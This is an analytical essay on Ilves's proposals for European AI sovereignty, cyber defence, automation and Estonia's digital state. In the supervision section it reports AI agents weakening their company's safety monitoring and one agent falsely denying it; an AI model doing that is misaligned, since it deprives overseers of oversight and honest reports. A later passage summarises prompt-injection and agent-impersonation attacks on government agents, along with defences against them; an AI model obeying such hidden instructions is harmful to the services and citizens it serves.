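The order gave those partners a reason to join. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country. British officials had helped to test Fable 5, but their country got no exemption. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even with a shared grievance, the partners are still far from having a shared model. The coalition could train one, pool computing power or bargain with Washington as a group, and these options would need very different budgets.

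### How much independence to buy

Many European politicians drew a stronger conclusion than Ilves had. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty from Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who agree on little else. The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package was published nine days before the order. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the package would apply the approach that observers had long recommended against Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States. Ilves and Osula's earlier example about China therefore now applies to the United States, and the replacement costs they warned about would be far larger for cloud services than for 5G masts.

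In *Get over your X*, the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations argues for limited European independence from American technology. The paper opens with an imagined presidential order of November 2026 that lets Donald Trump shut off American digital services. The think tank recommends that Europe develop "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape its most dangerous dependencies, and it expects an American backlash.

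The article in Eesti Elu argues the opposite, a position close to Ilves's own. According to the article, duplicating data centres and cloud platforms without a global market wastes money, and excluding useful foreign technology weakens alliances and creates new kinds of lock-in, so Europe could end up with fewer choices.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the June order may have been misguided or disproportionate but rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support this reading, since American customers also lost access and the government backed down within three weeks.

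The motive behind the order affects the remedy, though not the harm to a hospital that loses its software. If the order was a clumsy reaction to a security report, advance notice and exemptions for allies would prevent most of the harm, and Ilves's wish to work with American companies still makes sense. If Washington might cut off access to win a dispute, Europe needs systems it can run without American permission, at least for essential services. Planning only for the first case would be imprudent. The "just enough" approach costs much less than full independence and is compatible with what Ilves wrote, although he never says which services should come first.

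### Cooperation on rules at the Council of Europe

Ilves experienced a different kind of cooperation among democracies when he chaired a Council of Europe committee on AI and human rights in 2018 and 2019. The Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on human rights dimensions of automated data processing* describes the committee's mandate as studying how algorithms and AI affect people's rights and preparing for possible common standards. It had 13 members, seven from governments and six independent experts. Canada, Japan, the United States and companies could attend without a vote. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018), staff from Google and Microsoft took part in the September 2018 meeting, where the committee wanted its main text to be "innovation-neutral" while warning of specific risks.

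The Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing* lists the four texts the committee produced. Two were studies, one on responsibility for AI and one on cross-border defamation cases. The other two were a declaration on how algorithms can manipulate people, which the member governments adopted in February 2019, and a non-binding recommendation on algorithms and human rights, which they adopted in April 2020. The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and automation* presented the recommendation as a call for the organisation's 47 member states to take a precautionary approach.

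The committee's final draft, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, devotes a paragraph to the problem that the 2020 paper covers only in a footnote. The experts warned that people can lose essential services when a private company withdraws a system that transport or telecommunications depend on, and they wanted states to have contingency plans. They were thinking of commercial decisions, not government orders, but a backup would help in both cases. The draft is a group's work and doesn't show what Ilves himself thought, but it makes it likely that he knew of the problem when he and Osula wrote their paper in January 2020.

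The committee was also stricter than Ilves later became. In its draft, it told states to refuse systems so opaque that human oversight becomes impractical, whereas in 2025 he wanted high-risk systems to pass an audit within 30 days.

Cooperation on rules is much easier to arrange than the joint AI development Ilves now favours. The Council of Europe budgeted €34,100 a year for the committee's meetings, plus two half-time staff posts, and governments could accept a non-binding text without giving anything up. A shared AI model would cost billions, and the partners would have to agree where to put the data centres and whose companies to pay. However, of the five countries he names for his coalition, all but South Korea already take part in the Council of Europe, the UK and Ukraine as members and Canada and Japan as observers.

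## Cyberattack, war and the position of small digital states

Most of what Ilves proposes for Europe's AI industry would take years to produce results. Cyberattacks are a more immediate problem. He addressed them in *AI and (digital) resilience*, three months before his CEPA article, arguing that AI has made attacks so cheap and fast that only organisations that use AI throughout their defences can cope.

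The article is in *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe's potential*, an issue that The European Files posted on 27 January 2025. Ilves probably finished it in the last weeks of 2024, because he says that autumn's American hurricanes happened "this year" and mentions the use of TikTok in Romania's election.

### Cheaper attacks

Until recently, a criminal gang could send only as many convincing phishing emails, or write as much malware, as its skilled members had time for, but AI removes that limit. Ilves describes scams tailored to one person using public information, and faked voices of chief executives that trick staff into emptying company accounts. He also cites Big Sleep, a Google AI system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability in 2024. He thinks it is only a small step from an AI that finds a vulnerability to one that writes the attack exploiting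 it.

Ilves expects more attacks that combine the digital and the physical. Russian cyberattacks have preceded missile strikes on Ukraine, with the aim of spreading panic and slowing the emergency services. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, disinformation linked to Russia, China and Cuba misdirected American rescue work. As costs fall, he expects ordinary criminals to copy these methods.

Ilves recommends using AI and automation at four stages. To prevent attacks, organisations should use AI to search their own code for weaknesses and send their staff fake scams as practice. To detect attacks, algorithms should look for small anomalies in large amounts of data. During an attack, automated systems should reroute traffic and start backups. Afterwards, AI tools should help restore data and trace how the attacker got in. He thinks the hardest part is organisational, because these measures need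 new teams, budgets and reporting lines.

### His figures and the evidence from 2026

Ilves gives several figures for the threat without citing sources. The most striking is that 56% of cyberattacks use AI to gain access to a system. This figure closely matches a result in *The Emerging Threat of AI-driven Cyber Attacks*, a 2022 literature review by Guembe and colleagues, who found that 56% of the AI-driven attack techniques they had identified belonged to the access and penetration phase. Their result is a share of techniques described by researchers and doesn't measure how many real attacks use AI, so if this is his source, he misread it.

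His other figures are sounder, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. The 106% yearly rise in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, resembles a count that the network company Zayo published in 2024, based on its own customers. The average cost of a data breach, over €4 million, is consistent with IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million, which covers breaches of every kind.

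Newer evidence supports his general point better than his own numbers do. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a 2026 white paper by Estonian officials, academics and companies (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues), reports that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A chart in the same paper shows a fall from 2.3 years in 2018 to 10 hours in 2026. The two series clearly measure different things, but both show that defenders have lost most of the time they once had to install a fix. The fall to five days had mostly happened before AI could write good attack code, so AI cannot have caused all of it.

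Attackers can also get capable models easily. Nobody can monitor or cut off a criminal who runs a downloadable model on private machines. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cyber security. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore have roughly six months to find and fix flaws before attackers can search for them with equally good tools. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, argues that even a brief lead can give an enormous advantage in cyber security, and that the EU must keep its access to the best American models. Ilves's plan to counter AI attacks with AI also depends on that access, though he doesn't mention this. ENISA, the EU agency that he wants to lead much of the work, lost its access in June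 2026.

### Targets for 2030

Ilves thinks Europe already has the laws it needs on product security, essential services and digital identity. What it lacks is execution. Many countries contribute almost nothing to the cross-border sharing of threat information, and governments' cyber forces remain national while the companies they protect operate across the continent. He wants the Commission and ENISA to adopt an action plan with numerical targets for 2030:

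- Over 80% of Europeans regularly use secure electronic identity.
- Over 10% of government and business technology spending goes to security.
- Organisations report over 95% of vulnerabilities and incidents on sharing platforms.
- The first automated response to common incidents takes less than five minutes on average.
- Damage from disruptive and destructive cyberattacks falls by 30%.
- Over 75% of citizens and employees pass training on cyber security and disinformation.

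The digital identity target is the easiest to check but among the hardest to reach. Ilves says usage is above 90% in Estonia but in single digits in many large countries. According to Handa and colleagues, EU member states are working to make digital identity wallets broadly available by late 2026. That would remove one obstacle, but people would still need a reason to use them.

Two other targets are hard to measure. Nobody can tell whether organisations report 95% of incidents without knowing how many they hide or never notice. Ilves gives no starting figure for the 30% cut in damage, and he doesn't say whether he means 30% below the 2024 level or below what a growing threat would otherwise cause.

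He also calls for 1,000 new "red teams", about 37 for each member state. These groups attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Assuming five people per team, Europe would need 5,000 specialists in a field where he says it already has too few. AI tools would let each team test more systems, but he doesn't say who would employ the teams or which systems they would test first.

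### When people are too slow

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. Ilves calls this idea "quaint" and says it fails against attacks that move faster than people or organisations can. He says this right after his examples of rerouting traffic, starting backup resources and restoring functions, and for measures like these he is right. Tools against denial-of-service attacks already act without waiting for approval. A flood of traffic can take down a service before the duty officer has read the alert, and if the software blocks the wrong visitors, someone can unblock them.

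Ilves's target is less demanding than his rhetoric suggests, since an operator on shift could approve a prepared measure within five minutes. Volume is the better argument for automation, because no team can approve thousands of measures a day at that pace.

Other steps are easy to reverse on the network, but their effects are not. Raieste and colleagues point out that an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt, while a defender's false alarm can isolate a hospital or freeze a payment system. A technician can reconnect the hospital in minutes, but this does not help a patient whose test results arrived too late. The decision to automate should therefore depend on what a mistake would do to people, as well as whether someone can undo the command.

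Ilves stated a principle in his interview with Handa and colleagues that leads to a similar conclusion. He wants safeguards and means of redress good enough to keep the human consequences of a system's mistakes minimal, so that governments can take more risks and learn faster. By that standard, software could block suspicious traffic on its own, but disconnecting a hospital would need either a person's approval or a fallback that staff had tested in practice.

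In the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste and colleagues offer a more careful version of Ilves's claim. They would let AI contain low-consequence incidents without waiting for a person, under rules set beforehand. Parliament would grant defenders this authority in advance, under specific conditions and only for systems inside the country, and courts could review its use afterwards. This requires new law, which is hard to reconcile with Ilves's view that Europe has enough law. The paper presents itself as a contribution to debate, so Estonia has not committed itself to the idea. Nortal, an IT company that works for governments, also helped to write it.

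In *The Agentic State*, from May 2025, Ilves and colleagues use a gentler term, expecting a "human on the loop" who supervises the machine's decisions instead of making them. They also give AI a longer list of tasks, which includes raising alert levels, dispatching repair teams, answering requests for help and handling the first public announcements in a crisis. Some of these go well beyond rerouting traffic. A government can correct a false public warning, for example, but some people will already have acted on it. The white paper also raises the danger that automated defences misread an ambiguous signal and escalate a conflict, but leaves it as an open question.

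Supervision works only while the supervisor can see what the system is doing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

Ilves told Handa and colleagues that in a successful future Ukraine, defence systems would "coordinate autonomously while preserving democratic oversight". He didn't say whether a machine could decide to fire. The law firm CMS reports that the European Parliament and Austria, among others, want strict limits on lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The argument from speed has some force for a missile that must hit an incoming drone within seconds, but it is much weaker for an attack on people, where a mistake is irreversible and there is often time to ask a human.

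### What he draws from Ukraine

Ilves told Pearce that the decisive factor in keeping the Ukrainian state working after the full-scale invasion of 2022 was its ability to move quickly when something unforeseen happened, rather than redundancy, certification or formal standards. He calls this agility the country's "superpower". Ukraine moved almost all its government systems into the cloud within weeks and launched new services just as fast.

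Ilves saw the difference in pace himself when Estonia was building a government app and its developers worked with the team behind Ukraine's. The Estonians were still editing the meeting notes, figuratively speaking, when the Ukrainians came back with their part finished and asked what was next. Estonians had joked in the 1990s about how slow Western Europeans were, and now they felt slow themselves.

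Ukraine's speed, however, built on years of preparation. Ilves himself writes that the country had been under constant Russian cyberattack since 2014 and had built up strong public and private capabilities. The move to the cloud also needed companies abroad that would take the data, which a government cannot improvise. Redundancy also helped Estonia in 2017, when it had to suspend the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. According to Raieste and colleagues, the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were. Tested backups help with problems that a state has planned for, and speed is most useful for the rest.

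Ilves concludes that Europe would learn best by working side by side with Ukraine. He wants Ukrainian teams and companies included in all of Europe's operational and technical cooperation on cyber security, without waiting for Ukraine to join the EU. This view has since become more common. *Empowering Ukraine* (2026), from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, recommends faster functional, political and societal integration before accession, and Hlivco (2026) describes Ukraine's expertise in cyber and information warfare as extensive. Ilves does not address the practical problem of how much secret threat information governments would share with a country whose networks Russia is constantly trying to enter, and neither of the later works settles it.

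### Military AI

The AI Continent Action Plan did not cover military or intelligence AI, which Ilves considers crucial to Ukraine's success. He wants Europe to fund "outcome-driven" research modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA typically sets a difficult technical goal, pays outside teams to reach it and stops funding those that fall behind. For example, a European agency could ask for a drone that can navigate despite jamming, without prescribing how. Ilves gives the idea two sentences and proposes no budget or institution.

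Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that EU leaders increasingly describe AI as a strategic capability, alongside energy security and chip supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the Commission now favours fast, cheap and adaptable defence innovation, partly because of lessons from Ukraine, but that Europe has no clear account of which conflicts it is preparing for, what military effects it wants or what political limits it would keep. An agency cannot pay for outcomes until someone has chosen them, so this gap would hold back Ilves's proposal more than a shortage of money would.

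Ukraine has an advantage here because soldiers can tell a developer within days whether a product works. Estonian companies already use this feedback. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a case study for the research institute RAND Europe, reports that the surveillance company DefSecIntel opened a maintenance and development centre in Ukraine, where its staff make changes on the spot in response to feedback from military users.

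### Why Estonia does well

Ilves told Pearce that Estonia has kept up the pace of change better than most countries, mainly because its leaders expect technology to matter. He could go to any senior official and none would question the importance of doing technology well, though they sometimes chose the wrong approach or lacked resources. If he is right, other countries cannot buy this expectation, but they don't need to be small or rich to have it.

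Ilves and colleagues argue that AI agents could give small administrations abilities they could never afford to hire, such as expert legal drafting. This matters to small states because they have few taxpayers to share fixed costs. Estonia, with under 1.4 million people, has spent millions of euros redesigning services for events such as the birth of a child. In their white paper, Ilves and colleagues do not measure how much agents would save, and they admit to being relatively optimistic about the technology's reliability.

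Agents would also give attackers a new target. In the October 2025 version, Ilves and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in the material an agent reads, impersonate a trusted agent, or use one agent to gain another's access rights. They propose monitoring agents' behaviour, giving each agent a cryptographic identity, and quarantining compromised agents while keeping essential services running.

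A state that rents its abilities also depends on whoever supplies them. For this, Ilves and colleagues divide government technology into three parts with different owners:

| Part | Examples | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud services, AI chips, data storage | Commercial suppliers, with government as a tenant |
| Shared building blocks | Digital identity, payments, secure messaging | Public–private ventures or open-source groups |
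| Governance | Legal rules in code, audits, appeals, off switches | The state |

As with autonomy by design, the state controls what the technology may do without owning all of it. In his interview with Handa and colleagues, Ilves adds that suppliers cannot lock in a government that publishes its code, training data and decision logs.

But a state's own off switch would not have helped in June 2026, when the problem was keeping a model available. The white paper proposes portability as a partial answer, including software that picks the best available model for each task and could switch if one disappeared. This would help a tax office more than a cyber defence team that needs the newest model. Version 1.0 does not cover the sovereignty implications of AI in depth, as its authors acknowledge.

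### Whether a head start becomes a handicap

In the article that followed her conversation with Ilves, Ionan argues that advanced digital governments may be the least prepared for agentic AI. Their trained officials, established procedures and satisfied citizens suit the older model, so these governments have to unlearn habits that less advanced countries never formed. Estonia's early AI assistants are an example.

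Ukraine supports this less clearly than it seems to. Friends of Europe reports that 24 million Ukrainians use the state's Diia app and that the government is building its AI services on top of it. Ukraine is therefore an advanced digital state too, and its existing system is helping it adopt AI. Old software and fixed routines may hold a government back more than digital success itself does. The Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?* says that Estonia is already building an agentic state, but its evidence is mostly targets, such as 50% economic growth within a decade.

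### From digital government to defence

Huismans and colleagues find that Estonia's success with public services has not yet led to equal progress in its armed forces. Microsoft commissioned the research, but RAND kept editorial control, and the findings do not promote digitalisation. Some analysts consider the Estonian military sceptical of new technology. It can afford few expensive mistakes and has had to put air defence and ammunition first. The defence ministry published its first AI strategy only in March 2025 and admitted that its institutions had little AI expertise. It now plans to spend 30–50% of its yearly research budget on AI for defence.

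After the cyberattacks of 2007, Estonia created a cyber unit within its volunteer Defence League, which gives the state access to private-sector specialists. Estonian teams finished in the top three of NATO's Locked Shields cyber exercise every year from 2022 to 2024. The government also keeps a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a data centre from which it could run critical services even if an enemy occupied Estonian cities. Technology developed by Guardtime, Ilves's former employer, protects the embassy's records.

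Digital government also gives attackers more targets. Estonia recorded 6,515 cyber incidents with a real impact in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023. A country that offers every public service online suffers more from an outage than one that still has paper forms and service counters.

Estonia has limits that good government cannot remove. Software cannot replace a large army, and the data embassy needs a friendly host country. Raieste and colleagues write that no country can sustain the rarest cyber skills alone, including the testing of new AI systems, and that allies should pool them. Estonia also depends on foreign companies for leading AI models and the chips to run them. In *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, an AI developer asked what would happen if Western powers turned off their models.

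RSIS suggests that small states should make themselves hard to replace. Singapore has done this with data centres, undersea cables and large investments from Google and Amazon. Estonia's closest equivalent is probably military robotics. Huismans and colleagues report that 18 countries are testing or using a ground robot made by the Estonian company Milrem. The robots give Estonia's allies a reason to value its industry, but they give Estonia little leverage over the American companies that supply its AI.
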